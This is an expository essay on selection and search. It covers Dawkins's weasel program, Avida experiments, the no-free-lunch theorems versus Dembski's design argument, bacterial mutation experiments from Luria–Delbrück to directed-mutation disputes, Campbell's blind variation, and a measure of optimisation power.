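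Dawkins's own program does not lock correct letters in place, although people sometimes describe it as if it did. Any character in any copy can change, including a correct one. Correct letters survive because there are so many copies. Suppose the program makes 100 copies, with a 5% chance that each character changes to one of the other 26. When 27 of the 28 characters are right, about 24 of the copies will be unchanged, so the next parent will almost certainly be at least as good as the last. Only about one copy in 2,100 corrects the final letter without spoiling another, so that letter alone takes around 21 generations.

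Cumulative selection also needs inheritance. Clouds sometimes look like weasels and sometimes break into smaller clouds. Dawkins points out that they could undergo cumulative selection only if the smaller clouds resembled their parent more than they resembled other clouds, and if a cloud's shape affected its chances of surviving and producing copies.

### The programmer's target

The usual objection is that the programmer supplied the answer. The TalkOrigins Archive's *Claim CF011.1* cites a 1998 article by the creationists Werner Gitt and Carl Wieland as a source for it, and replies that Dawkins meant to demonstrate selection, not the whole of evolution. Salvo's *The Weasel Program* makes the same objection and adds that the program builds on strings of gibberish, whereas natural selection tends to eliminate whatever does not function.

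Dawkins had already conceded the point about the target, writing in his book that the model is "misleading in important ways". The program scores each generation by its resemblance to a distant ideal, which evolution does not have.

The target cannot by itself explain why the program needs 43 generations and the monkey 10^40 attempts, because both have the same target. The difference is that the program gives partial credit to strings that partly match it. If every string except the target scored the same, the program would also need something like 10^40 strings.

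The scoring's contribution can be roughly estimated. Picking out one string of 28 characters from all possible ones takes about 133 bits, and choosing the best of 100 copies in each generation supplies at most log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits. A program that keeps one copy in 100 therefore cannot reliably find an arbitrary sentence of that length in fewer than about 20 generations, however good its scoring. The critics are right that the sentence came from the scoring rule, but the program does show that a process with blind trials and no foresight can extract it a little at a time, with very little computation.

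Dawkins next wrote a program with no target. It draws branching figures from nine numerical genes, and each offspring differs from its parent by one step in one gene. Some of the results look like insects. But a person picks the parent of each generation by eye, so the program models breeding, and critics could still say that intelligence was doing the selecting.

### Digital organisms that learned logic

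A more demanding experiment removed both the distant target and the human chooser. Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, in *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003), used the software platform Avida, in which small computer programs copy themselves, mutate and compete. Each program, or "digital organism", is a loop of instructions from a set of 26. The researchers wrote the ancestor by hand, using 15 instructions that copied it efficiently and 35 that did nothing. Every population began with 3,600 identical copies of this ancestor and stayed at that size, because each newborn replaced an existing organism.

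Organisms needed energy to execute their instructions, so those with more energy copied themselves sooner. An organism could increase its supply by reading strings of 32 binary digits and producing the correct output for a logic function. The only logical operation in the instruction set was nand, which gives 0 if both inputs are 1 and 1 otherwise. Organisms had to combine it with other instructions to perform any of the nine functions that the researchers rewarded. Each function multiplied an organism's energy supply by 2^*n*, where *n* is the smallest number of nand operations needed to perform it.

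The hardest of the nine functions was EQU, which gives 1 where two strings have the same digit and 0 where they differ. It takes at least five nand operations, and performing it multiplied an organism's energy supply by 32. An output with one wrong digit out of 32 received no reward. The shortest program the researchers could write for EQU had 19 instructions. No single mutation could give the ancestor even the simplest of the nine functions.

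The researchers ran 50 populations, each long enough for nearly 16,000 generations at the ancestor's speed. EQU evolved in 23 of them.

They then ran 36 variants of the experiment, with ten populations in each, withholding the reward for one or two of the eight simpler functions. EQU still evolved in 124 of the 360 populations (34%), and at least once in every variant, so no particular function or pair of functions was essential. Finally, they ran 50 populations in which they rewarded only EQU, and it did not evolve in any of them.

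These last populations tried more genotypes on average, 21.5 million compared with 12.2 million when every function earned a reward, because their organisms tended to have smaller genomes and reproduce faster. Both numbers are tiny compared with the roughly 5.6 × 10^70 possible genomes of the ancestor's length. Rewarding the simpler functions mattered far more than the number of trials. The difference between no successes and 23 is far too large to be luck, but it does not prove that EQU can never evolve without those rewards, since a success rate of nearly 6% would give no successes in 50 populations about one time in twenty.

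### Parts that all have to be there

Lenski and colleagues traced one population's history in detail. EQU appeared at the 111th step in the line of descent, counting only generations in which the offspring differed from its parent. Of those steps, 45 increased fitness, 48 made no difference and 18 reduced it. The 110th step was among the most harmful. It destroyed the organism's ability to perform NAND, one of the simplest functions, and cut its fitness by more than half. The next mutation produced EQU. When the researchers reversed the harmful mutation, EQU disappeared, which showed that EQU depended on it.

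The first organism to perform EQU had 60 instructions, and disabling any one of 35 of them destroyed the function. This is very close to what Paley noticed in the watch, and to what the biochemist Michael Behe later called irreducible complexity. Behe and other advocates of intelligent design argue that a system which fails when any part is missing could not have evolved gradually, because the earlier versions would have been useless. In Avida the earlier versions could not perform EQU but were useful for other things, and 22 of the 35 essential instructions were also necessary for simpler functions.

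The experiment also avoids the complaint about gibberish, because the line of descent consists of organisms that could reproduce. And although the researchers specified which functions to reward, they did not specify how to perform them. The 23 populations arrived at different solutions, in which between 17 and 43 instructions were necessary for EQU. (The figure of 17 is too low, because that genome had some redundancy.)

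Critics might still say that the researchers rigged the result by choosing a function that could build on simpler useful ones. Lenski and colleagues reply that this is what evolutionary theory requires, and that EQU never evolved when they removed the other rewards. This is a good answer to anyone who claims that selection cannot build a system of interdependent parts even in principle. It doesn't show that the earlier stages of any real organ were useful, which biologists have to establish case by case. The rewards were also much larger than advantages in nature usually are. Because they multiply, an organism that performed all nine functions would receive energy about 33 million times as fast as an otherwise identical one that performed none.

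### The no-free-lunch theorems

The two simulations found good outcomes only when they rewarded partial success. Two theorems state this dependence on the problem much more generally. *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (Wolpert and Macready, 1997) starts with a finite set *X* of candidates and a finite set *Y* of scores. A problem is a function *f* that gives each candidate a score. There are |*Y*|^|*X*| possible problems, where |*X*| and |*Y*| are the sizes of the two sets.

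A search algorithm *a* is a rule that takes the candidates examined so far, together with their scores, and specifies a new candidate to examine next. After *m* candidates, the search has produced an ordered list of *m* scores, *d*. The first theorem states that for any two algorithms *a*₁ and *a*₂, any *m* and any list *d*,

Σ P(*d* | *f*, *m*, *a*₁) = Σ P(*d* | *f*, *m*, *a*₂),

where each sum runs over every possible problem *f*. In other words, if every problem counts equally, all algorithms are equally likely to produce any given list of scores. It follows that they do equally well on any measure calculated from that list, such as the best score found so far.

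Suppose, for example, that three boxes, A, B and C, each contain a 0 or a 1, which makes eight possible problems. A searcher who wants a 1 may open two of the boxes. One method is to open A and then B. A more flexible method is to open A, then open B if A contained a 1 or C if A contained a 0.

| Contents of A, B, C | Scores seen by opening A, then B | Scores seen with the flexible method |
|---|---|---|
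| 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

Each method produces each of the four possible lists exactly twice and finds a 1 in six of the eight problems. The flexible method does better when only C contains a 1 and worse when only B does. It gains nothing overall because, across all eight problems, the number in A is unrelated to the numbers in B and C.

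If the contents of C are always the opposite of those of A, only four problems remain. The flexible method finds a 1 in all of them, while opening A and then B fails in one. In the other four problems, where C matches A, the flexible method fails twice and the fixed order once, so each method fails twice across all eight. The flexible method is an advantage only to someone who has reason to think that a 0 in A makes a 1 in C more likely.

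The same holds for more sophisticated searches. Hill climbing repeatedly examines the neighbours of the current candidate and moves to the best of them. Wolpert and Macready note that, averaged over all problems, it is no better at finding high scores than moving to the worst neighbour or choosing at random. Their second theorem extends the result to problems that change during the search. If a one-to-one rule turns the current problem into another at each step, all algorithms do equally well from the second candidate onwards, averaged equally over every possible sequence of such changes.

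Both theorems count only distinct candidates, so they ignore computing time and the effort an algorithm wastes by examining the same candidate twice. They also don't show how well an algorithm does on any particular problem, and Wolpert and Macready stress that the theorems are consistent with many general-purpose algorithms working well in practice. An algorithm's performance depends on how closely it fits the problems people actually give it.

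### Dembski's argument against evolution

William Dembski named his 2002 book *No Free Lunch* after these theorems. In it he argues that Darwinian evolution cannot generate specified complexity, the property he looks for with his explanatory filter. *Icons of ID* (2004), published on The Panda's Thumb, a blog that criticises intelligent design, dates his use of the theorems to 1999, when he presented his conclusion as essentially a corollary of them.

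He treats evolution as a search through genomes, each scored by a fitness function. Such a search does no better than blind guessing when averaged over all possible fitness functions. It can succeed only if the function suits it, and only a tiny fraction of functions do. He concludes that whoever or whatever selected the function supplied the information that evolution seems to create.

This argument looks strong when applied to Dawkins's program. Suppose a run examines 10,000 different strings. Its probability of reaching the *Hamlet* sentence, averaged over every possible way of scoring strings, is about 8 × 10^−37, the same as that of 10,000 random guesses. At most about two scorings in 10^36 can therefore give it an even chance or better, since otherwise the average would be higher. Finding one of those scorings at random would be at least as hard as finding the sentence. Dembski calls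 this displacement, because the difficulty moves from the search to the choice of a search. He developed the idea in a draft paper that he emailed to Wolpert, Dawkins and other critics, according to The Panda's Thumb's *Dembski and "No Free Lunch", Reprise* (2005).

Wolpert rejected the application of the theorems to evolution. The FRDB Archives reproduce his review of the book from an old internet forum. In it, he calls Dembski's arguments "fatally informal and imprecise" and says the book is "written in jello". He mainly objects that Dembski never specifies the biological process precisely enough for anyone to apply the theorems to it. He adds that living things do not all search one fixed fitness function, because a change in one species alters what counts as fit for others. He cites then-recent results suggesting that the theorems fail under this kind of coevolution.

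The complaint about imprecision is much stronger than the one about coevolution. A changing fitness function isn't enough to escape the theorems, since the second theorem covers some kinds of change. In a later paper on coevolution, Wolpert and Macready found that some algorithms have an overall advantage when players train against each other to produce a champion, but that the theorems still hold in the coevolution typical of biology, where there is no champion. Dembski told another mathematical critic that he was not offering a strict proof that natural mechanisms could not generate specified complexity.

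Wolpert and the biologist Allen Orr objected mainly that evolution is more complicated than the model. The Panda's Thumb's *Criticisms of Dembski's No Free Lunch go unnoticed ... again and again* (2011) reports that Eric Holloway, a supporter of Dembski, argued that these critics thereby accepted that the theorems apply to a simple search for the fittest genotype. The theorems do apply to such a search, but they constrain its average performance over every conceivable assignment of fitness to genotypes. They don't prevent it from doing well on the assignments that occur in nature.

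Dembski's displacement argument has the same weakness. The arithmetic is sound, but it applies to evolution only if something drew the fitness function at random from the complete list, with every function equally likely, which no biologist believes. Dembski can reject this hypothesis as safely as Arbuthnot rejected the fair coin, but the rejection is no better evidence of a designer than Arbuthnot's was.

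### What the problem contributes

Even if scores can only be whole numbers from 0 to 28, almost every way of scoring all the strings in Dawkins's search is a table of numbers with no rule behind it, and writing down a typical table would take about 6 × 10^40 bits. Dawkins's rule, "count the matching characters", fits on one line. If fitness followed a typical table, changing a single letter of an animal's DNA would be as likely to ruin it as replacing the entire genome at random.

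Real organisms are not like this. Gyges observes in *Counting Arguments and AI* that most things that work resemble other things that work. Hands and feet have much the same bones in a slightly different arrangement, and the proteins with which people see red and green are about 96% alike. Producing the green protein from scratch would be extremely improbable, but producing it by modifying the red one would be fairly easy. Evolving a new protein depends on whether each step from one working version to another is small enough, which has little to do with the total number of possible proteins.

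Even in a well-behaved problem, small improvements can lead to a dead end. Reviewing Dawkins's later book *Climbing Mount Improbable* in the London Review of Books, the philosopher Jerry Fodor compares hill climbing to finding Carnegie Hall by taking random steps while someone says "warmer" or "colder". This works unless the walker meets an insurmountable obstacle or a local maximum, where every step is colder but the destination is elsewhere. Populations can sometimes get past such places. The Avida lineage did so when it lost NAND and then gained EQU, but only two organisms ever had the damaged genotype, and the mutation that rescued the lineage came immediately afterwards.

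Whether there is a usable route to a particular organ is therefore an empirical question. In *Evolution's Logic of Credulity*, his reply to a critical review by Orr, Dembski accuses Darwinians of conflating what is realistically possible with what is merely conceivable. Asking for evidence of a route in a given case is reasonable, but the no-free-lunch theorems cannot show that a route is missing, because they use no facts about the organ.

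The simulations also differ in how much of the outcome they specify in advance. Dawkins's scoring rule contains the entire target sentence. Avida rewards nine specified functions but doesn't specify the programs that perform them. A general tendency for similar genomes to have similar fitness helps selection towards eyes as much as towards wings. If this tendency is the information that Dembski says somebody must have put in, that information doesn't specify any particular outcome.

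Someone can still ask why the world has this tendency. *What Does the Study of Evolutionary Algorithms Contribute to the Design Debate?*, an article in the journal *Zygon*, develops an argument by the theologian Rope Kojonen that resembles the argument from the fine-tuning of physical constants. Programmers must choose the features of an evolutionary algorithm and its environment carefully to get good results in a reasonable time, so perhaps the conditions that let natural selection work also need an explanation. This argument is more modest than Dembski's because it accepts that selection produced the organisms. It has the same form as De Moivre's reply to Bernoulli, with the fitness function in place of the die, and the same difficulty, since nobody knows how probable such conditions would be if no one had arranged them.

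Programmers' experience does support the narrower conclusion that a successful search owes part of its success to the problem. In *No Free Lunch*, a commentary for the Santa Fe Institute's press, Strauss and Balasubramanian remark that many papers would never appear if their authors had to explain how they got round the theorem. Wolpert and Macready likewise warn against generalising from an algorithm's results on a few sample problems. A search that does ten times better than random guessing on one problem may do no better than guessing on the next, and somebody who sees only the first result could easily credit the searcher with an ability that depends on how that problem's good solutions happened to be arranged.

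## The test of whether bacterial mutations are blind

Mutations in Dawkins's program and in Avida are blind because the programmers made them so. Biologists had to test whether the same is true of living cells, and in the early 1940s many of them doubted it was true of bacteria. When a virus attacks a culture of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*, the cloudy liquid clears within a few hours as the bacteria die. It often turns cloudy again later because a few bacteria have survived and multiplied. Their descendants resist that virus but usually remain vulnerable to others. The resistance matched the threat so exactly that many people thought the virus must have caused it.

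Luria and Delbrück (1943), in *Mutations of Bacteria from Virus Sensitivity to Virus Resistance*, compared two explanations of how bacteria become resistant to a virus. Under the acquired immunity hypothesis, every bacterium has the same small chance of surviving exposure to the virus, and survivors pass their immunity on to their offspring. Under the mutation hypothesis, a bacterium occasionally becomes resistant while the culture is still growing, before any exposure to the virus, and its offspring inherit the resistance. Both processes end with a culture full of resistant bacteria. Nobody could look for resistant bacteria beforehand, because the only way to recognise one was to expose it to the virus.

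Luria first tried to measure whether the proportion of resistant bacteria rises as a culture grows, which the mutation hypothesis implies. His results varied so much from day to day that they seemed useless. In an introduction to a 2001 edition of Luria and Delbrück's paper, Robert Robbins quotes Luria's recollection of how he solved the problem. At a faculty dance in February 1943, he was teasing a colleague who was losing at a slot machine when the man hit the jackpot. Luria realised that he could use the variation in his counts to test the hypothesis.

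### Two hypotheses with the same mean

If the virus induces resistance, each of the hundreds of millions of bacteria in a culture has a tiny, independent chance of surviving. The number of survivors then follows a Poisson distribution, the usual distribution for counts of rare independent events. Its variance, the average squared distance from the mean, equals the mean. If cultures average 30 survivors, almost all cultures will have between 15 and 45.

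If resistance comes from mutations that occur before the virus arrives, the number of mutations in a culture still follows a Poisson distribution, but the number of resistant bacteria does not. A mutation in the last generation before the virus produces one resistant bacterium, while a mutation ten generations earlier produces 1,024. The earlier mutation is 1,024 times less likely, because there were only 1/1,024 as many bacteria to mutate. Each generation therefore contributes the same number of resistant bacteria on average, but those from early mutations are concentrated in a few cultures, in large numbers.

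Robbins illustrates the difference with 64 bacteria, 12 of them resistant, in eight groups of eight. The mean is 1.5 resistant bacteria per group however they are arranged, but the variance depends on the arrangement. If somebody mixes the bacteria before dividing them up, the variance is also about 1.5. If each group instead consists of close relatives, one group might contain eight resistant bacteria, another four, and the other six none. The variance would then be 7.75.

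### The counts

Luria started each culture with only 50 to 500 bacteria, so that it was unlikely to contain a resistant one at the start. When the cultures had stopped growing, he spread all or part of each on a plate already coated with virus and counted the colonies that appeared. Each colony came from one resistant bacterium. To check the counting, he also took ten samples from each of three cultures. The table compares these checks with the two largest experiments on separate cultures.

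| Source of the counts | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Ten samples from one culture | 16.7 | 15 |
| Ten samples from another culture | 51.4 | 27 |
| Ten samples from a third culture | 3.3 | 3.8 |
| 100 separate cultures, a quarter of each plated | 10.12 | 6,270 |
| 87 separate cultures, the whole of each plated | 28.6 | 6,431 |

Samples from the same culture varied about as much as a Poisson distribution predicts. Separate cultures varied hundreds of times more, and smaller experiments with 5 to 20 cultures also showed far more variation than the distribution predicts.

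In the experiment with 100 cultures, the variance depended heavily on one culture, which had more than 500 colonies, at least 74% of the total. But the result holds without that culture. The other 99 averaged between 1.6 and 2.7 colonies each, so a Poisson distribution would leave at most about 20 of them with none, whereas 57 had none. The evidence against acquired immunity is even stronger in the experiment with 87 cultures. Under a Poisson distribution with a mean of 28.6, a culture would have no survivors about four times in ten trillion, yet 29 of the 87 had none.

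The cultures with no resistant bacteria also give an estimate of how often mutations happen. If *m* is the average number of mutations per culture, the Poisson distribution gives the proportion with no mutations as *p*₀ = e^(−*m*), so *m* = −ln(*p*₀). Here *p*₀ = 29/87, or one third, and *m* is 1.10. Each culture had about 240 million bacteria, which makes the mutation rate roughly three per billion cell divisions. If the virus had induced the resistance, *m* would also have been the average number of resistant bacteria per culture, but the observed average was 26 times larger.

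### How well does the mutation hypothesis fit?

Delbrück calculated that, if the mutation hypothesis was right, the standard deviation of the number of resistant bacteria per culture should typically be about √*C* / ln(*NCa*) times the mean, where *C* is the number of cultures, *N* the number of bacteria in each and *a* the mutation rate. This ratio comes to 1.5 for both large experiments. The observed ratios were 7.8 for the 100 cultures and 2.8 for the 87, while the hypothesis of acquired immunity predicted about 0.3 and 0.2. The mutation hypothesis was much closer, but it underestimated the variation. An estimate of the mutation rate from the average number of resistant bacteria was also about five times as high as the estimate from cultures with none. Luria and Delbrück traced both discrepancies to an excess of very large families of resistant bacteria. One explanation they considered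 for this excess was that mutations might be more frequent in actively growing cells.

Holmes, Ghafari and colleagues (2017), in *Luria-Delbrück, revisited*, reanalysed the two large experiments with methods unavailable in 1943. They added a third model, in which some resistance arises beforehand and some in response to the virus. For the 100 cultures, they ruled out purely induced resistance by an enormous margin, but the pure mutation model was only 2 to 2.8 times as probable as the mixed one, depending on prior assumptions about mutation rates. The best-fitting mixture has about one spontaneous mutation per culture and one induced survivor in every nine cultures. For the 87 cultures, the best fit had no induced resistance, but data that far from the model's predictions would still occur in fewer than one in 10,000 experiments. Holmes and colleagues suggest that contamination or some unknown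 process caused the mismatch.

Luria and Delbrück, like Arbuthnot, had considered too few hypotheses. The data are nearly as probable with a small induced contribution to resistance as without one, which mainly means that the experiment was not sensitive enough to detect such a contribution. The reanalysis is therefore not evidence for induced resistance.

The counts alone cannot rule out acquired immunity, because it could also produce a large variance if the chance of acquiring it differed enormously from one culture to the next. Repeated samples from one culture would not reveal such differences. Later experiments addressed this possibility more directly. In replica plating, which Joshua and Esther Lederberg introduced in 1952, a researcher presses a piece of velvet onto a plate of bacteria and uses it to print copies onto plates containing a drug or virus. The copies show where the resistant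 colonies are, and the researcher can then collect their relatives from the original plate. Biologists used this method to breed pure resistant strains from bacteria whose ancestors had never encountered the drug or virus.

Luria and Delbrück claimed to have proved only the case they studied and left open whether it was the general rule. Greenspan and Kukan (2024), in *Historical Highlight*, point out that another strain of *E. coli* might have produced results that were harder to interpret, in light of what biologists have since learned about how bacteria resist viruses. The best-known of these defences is CRISPR, in which some bacteria insert fragments of a virus's DNA into their own genomes and later use them to recognise that virus. The virus causes a change that protects against that virus in particular, and the offspring inherit it. So some heritable changes in bacteria are directed,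 although the machinery that makes them presumably evolved through ordinary mutation and selection.

### Bacteria that seemed to choose their mutations

Cairns, Overbaugh and Miller (1988) argued in *The origin of mutants* that the famous experiments could not have detected directed mutation even if it were common. A virus kills a sensitive bacterium quickly, but resistance appears only several generations after the DNA has changed. So a bacterium that responded to the virus with exactly the right mutation would die before the mutation could help. They therefore used starvation, which leaves bacteria time to respond. They put bacteria with a broken gene for digesting lactose on plates where lactose was the only food. The bacteria could not grow, but they stayed alive, and any that repaired the gene would form a colony.

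The spread of the counts suggested that some mutations arose during growth and others after plating. A few cultures had jackpots, as the mutation hypothesis predicts, but most of the counts lay closer together than it predicts. Results from 60 cultures of each of two strains roughly fitted a mixture of the two periods, with about 1.6 mutations per culture during growth in both strains, then about 2 more per culture after plating in one strain and about 7 more in the other.

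This shows when the mutations happened but not whether lactose influenced them. To find out, Cairns and colleagues varied when they added the lactose. With lactose from the start, plates had about 20 colonies after two days and gained about eight a day after that. When they waited one or three days before adding it, the new colonies also came one or three days later. They then looked for mutations that are useless to a cell starving on lactose, those that make bacteria resistant to the amino acid valine, and found that these did not accumulate. The bacteria seemed to be producing the mutation they needed and not others.

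Another of their examples was a spare gene that *E. coli* can use to digest lactose if the usual one is missing. Activating it takes at least two mutations, each with a frequency below 1 in 100 million during growth, and neither helps alone. If they were independent, fewer than one bacterium in 10^16 would acquire both, yet colonies appeared within about two weeks.

Cairns and colleagues proposed that bacteria "can choose which mutations they should produce", although they called their evidence "three or four rather ambiguous experiments". The mechanism they suggested is trial and error within a single cell, without foresight. A cell might make many slightly different RNA copies of a gene, test the protein each one produces, and convert the most successful copy back into DNA. The mutation would look directed only because the failed copies left no trace.

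Most later work used a different broken lactose gene, in what is called the Cairns–Foster system. Frenoy and Bonhoeffer (2018), in *Death and population dynamics affect mutation rate estimates and evolvability under stress*, describe the two main explanations that emerged. In the first, starvation triggers a stress response that raises the mutation rate across the genome. In the second, a few bacteria already have extra copies of the broken gene when they reach the plate. The gene still works slightly, so these bacteria can digest a little lactose and grow slowly. As they multiply and their descendants gain more copies, there are more chances for one copy to mutate back into working order. Neither explanation requires any mutation to be more likely because it would help the bacterium.

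Foster's 1997 results were particularly damaging to the original claim. She found that starving bacteria in the new system did acquire mutations that did not help them, in a gene on the same small loop of DNA as the lactose gene. The valine test had missed such mutations, perhaps because valine resistance depends on genes elsewhere.

Biologists still disagree about which explanation is right. *The σE stress response is required for stress-induced mutation and amplification* (2010) presents evidence against the explanation based on extra copies. Under that explanation, colonies with a repaired gene should have begun as cells with many broken copies, but they were already pure at the two-cell stage. Disabling one DNA-copying enzyme also eliminated the extra copies without reducing the number of repaired genes. Maisnier-Patin and Roth (2015) instead argue, in *The Origin of Mutants Under Selection*,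 that selection may explain the whole pattern with no increase in mutation. Nguyen, Maisnier-Patin and colleagues (2019), in *Selective Inbreeding*, attribute the 50 or so colonies that appear over five days to genetic crosses between the bacteria. All of them agree that lactose does not determine which mutation the cell makes.

Trials are hard to count in such experiments because failures are often invisible. Frenoy and Bonhoeffer found this in bacteria exposed to antibiotic doses too low to stop the population growing. If four bacteria die for every five divisions, the population grows by only one, so a researcher who looks only at its size will miss 80% of the opportunities for mutation. The antibiotic norfloxacin appeared to raise the mutation rate 14-fold, but the estimate fell to 6-fold when Frenoy and Bonhoeffer accounted for deaths. The apparent increase from another antibiotic, kanamycin,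 disappeared.

The fluctuation test is still useful for establishing when mutations arose. *Gene amplification mutations originate prior to selective stress in Acinetobacter baylyi* (2022) combines it with replica plating to show that another bacterial species acquired extra gene copies before it was starved.

### Uneven mutation and directed mutation

Suppose starvation makes every mutation ten times as frequent, whether helpful, useless or harmful. The mutation that lets a bacterium digest lactose then becomes more frequent just when the bacterium needs it, which could easily look like direction. Mutation is directed at a need only if the need raises the frequency of the helpful mutation more than that of the others, which is why the valine test mattered. *Is evolution Darwinian or/and Lamarckian?* (2009) calls stress-induced mutation "quasi-Lamarckian" because the environment affects how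 much variation there is but does not specifically produce the useful change.

Mutation can also be very uneven without being directed at anything. *Mutation bias and the predictability of evolution* (2023) describes an experiment by Couce and colleagues, who exposed 192 populations of *E. coli* to rising doses of an antibiotic. Some populations came from a normal strain and others from two strains with defective DNA repair, each prone to particular kinds of mutation. A strain's bias affected which mutations made it resistant. Knowing the bias therefore helps to predict how a population will adapt, even though the bias was present with or without the antibiotic.

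The recent dispute about plants concerns an intermediate case. In *Mutation bias reflects natural selection in Arabidopsis thaliana* (2022), J. Grey Monroe and colleagues reported that mutations in a small weed were about half as frequent within genes as in the surrounding DNA and about two-thirds less frequent in essential genes. They mostly studied plants bred in the laboratory with as little selection as possible, so that selection would not remove harmful mutations before they could count them. They proposed that chemical marks on the packaging of DNA, which are common in active genes, attract repair proteins.

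Wang, Ho and colleagues (2023), in *Re-evaluating evidence for adaptive mutation rate variation*, replied that many of the supposed mutations were errors in reading the DNA. Such errors are more common in some parts of the genome than in others, and the difference between essential and other genes disappeared when the team removed the doubtful cases. Monroe's group responded that the pattern remains in more strictly filtered data.

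There is also a theoretical objection. Protecting a single gene from mutation benefits a plant very little, because the benefit cannot exceed the rate of harmful mutations prevented, perhaps one in 100,000 per generation. Chance easily outweighs selection that weak. The proposed repair mechanism partly avoids this objection because it protects thousands of genes at once.

If Monroe and colleagues are right, mutation is not strictly blind, because harmful mutations are less common than if mutations fell evenly across the genome. But the plant would not be responding to a present need. A drought would not make mutations that help with drought any more likely, and lower mutation rates in essential genes would reduce the rare helpful mutations there as well as the harmful ones.

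### Campbell's blind variation and selective retention

The American psychologist Donald Campbell believed that human thought works much as evolution does. In *Blind Variation and Selective Retention in Creative Thought as in Other Knowledge Processes* (1960), he argued that every real gain in knowledge requires a way to produce variations, a consistent way to select among them, and a way to preserve those selected. He preferred "blind" to "random" because the variations need not be equally likely. A radar beam that sweeps the horizon in a fixed order is blind in his sense, because its direction at any moment does not depend on where the ships are.

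Campbell knew that people rarely rely on blind trial and error like this. Someone can look across a room instead of bumping into the furniture, and can imagine a chess move instead of playing it. He treated vision and thought as shortcuts, because looking takes less effort than moving blindly and a failed trial in the head does no harm. He held that each shortcut arose from earlier blind variation and selection, and that it still involves some blind search.

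This gives Campbell an answer to the regress Ryle described, in which every clever act needs earlier clever planning, because his chain of explanations ends in trials that were not clever. His central argument is also hard to dismiss. A thinker learns nothing from having an idea she already knows will work, and she has to try any other idea to find out whether it does.

But people can choose better than chance without knowing what will work. Suppose one in 20 of the compounds a chemist tries is an effective drug, when only one in 10,000 compounds picked at random would be. She doesn't know whether any particular compound will work, and most of her attempts fail, yet her choices are 500 times as likely to succeed as blind ones. The philosopher Paul Thagard made a similar objection in 1980, arguing that hypotheses, unlike mutations, are formed to solve particular problems. The psychologist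 Robert Sternberg likewise argued in 1998 that creative people's ideas are mostly "sighted".

Campbell could reply that the chemist's knowledge came from earlier blind trials. This may be true, but it makes his theory difficult to refute, because any successful guess then counts as evidence of earlier blind search. Dembski protected his theory in a similar way when he traced every apparent product of nature back to a designer. Campbell's position is stronger because people can observe variation and selection build up useful results in bacteria and in simulations. But even if such a process could have produced the chemist's knowledge, it may not have done so.

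Dean Keith Simonton, the psychologist who has defended the theory most persistently, later made blindness a matter of degree. He calls an idea sighted to the extent that the thinker is likely to produce it because she already knows it is useful. This version is easier to test, but it gives up the claim that creative thought is always blind, and the degree of blindness must instead be judged case by case.

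### Can evolution learn?

In *How Can Evolution Learn?* (2016), Richard Watson and Eörs Szathmáry argued that evolution has some of the abilities that people associate with learning, such as using past experience to do better in new situations. In their account, natural selection changes how organisms develop, and development determines what effects later mutations will have. Past selection can therefore influence later adaptation, even though selection seems only to favour whatever works now.

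Suppose a species has lived in some places where long legs were useful and others where short legs were, but uneven legs were always a disadvantage. Selection would favour a pattern of development in which the same genes control all the legs, so that a mutation in one of these genes would lengthen or shorten them all together. Mutations would be as blind as before, but far fewer of them would produce uneven legs, so the variation available to selection would reflect what worked in the past.

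Watson and Szathmáry compare this with a simple rule for learning in networks of nerve cells, which strengthens the connection between two cells that are active together. In simulations of genes that switch one another on and off, selection strengthens the links between genes when the organism does better with both active. Watson and other colleagues had shown in 2014 that a simulated network with a history of selection for several different patterns could later develop one of them from a partial or disordered start. Such networks can sometimes also produce new combinations of familiar parts. (The comparison between evolution and learning also has a more exact mathematical form, which relates small random mutations to gradient descent.)

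Watson and Szathmáry agree that selection cannot favour a pattern of development because it will be useful later. The shared control of the legs spreads because it makes well-matched legs more reliable now. Its usefulness in the next environment is a by-product, just as a student who looks for the rule behind practice questions may find that it also answers the exam.

Whether the by-product is useful depends on the environment. A species whose front and hind leg lengths are linked will adapt quickly if it next needs longer legs, but slowly if it needs long hind legs and short front ones, like a kangaroo's. The no-free-lunch theorems imply that evolved development can have an advantage only because environments tend to resemble earlier ones. Animal learning also depends on this resemblance, so the dependence limits the claim without refuting it.

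It is less clear how much this happens in nature. The simulations show that selection can shape variation in a helpful way, but the effect depends on how often the environment changes, how much the links between genes reduce fitness and how strong selection is. In real organisms, traits may also be linked for other reasons, such as the physics of growing tissue. Evidence that development produces useful variation therefore does not by itself show that past selection is the cause.

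Some people would also refuse to call this learning, because a lineage has no experiences and represents no goals. That is partly a dispute about words, but researchers could test the claim about performance much as Luria and Delbrück tested theirs, by comparing populations that are equally well adapted to their present conditions but have different histories. If evolution learns in Watson and Szathmáry's sense, populations whose past environments shared some structure with a new one should adapt to it faster than the others. They should lose this advantage when the new environment has nothing in common with their past ones.

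## An amoeba and a flatworm scored against random search

Researchers usually judge how well something searches by comparing two searches of the same kind, such as those of two populations facing the same antibiotic. Some have looked for a general scale of how far any process beats blind search, whether it is a chess program, a species or a single cell. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence, proposed a simple one in *Optimization* (2008), meant to apply to natural selection as well as to minds.

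To use it, an observer ranks all the possible outcomes by the objective and finds the share, *p*, that are at least as good as the one that occurred. The score is −log₂ *p* bits. The second-best of eight outcomes scores −log₂(2/8) = 2 bits. If only one outcome in a million is at least as good, the score is 19.9 bits. When the household with the dice bakes a loaf marked eight, which one recipe in 200 would equal or beat, the loaf scores 7.6 bits.

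If the baseline makes some outcomes more likely than others, the observer weights each outcome by its probability, and *p* becomes the baseline probability of doing at least this well. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, published a month later, Yudkowsky therefore treats a high score as strong evidence that some optimiser produced the outcome.

This sounds like Dembski's argument, and Yudkowsky says that audiences often ask whether he is repeating the creationists. He replies that the improbability of getting a rabbit by shaking a box of atoms is evidence against shaking, not against natural selection. But the measure shares a weakness with Dembski's filter, as a reader pointed out under the second post. The score depends only on how probable an outcome at least that good is without an optimiser. If every optimiser in some field achieves at least 100 bits, an outcome of 10 bits is evidence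 against an optimiser, even though chance does that well only once in 1,024 attempts.

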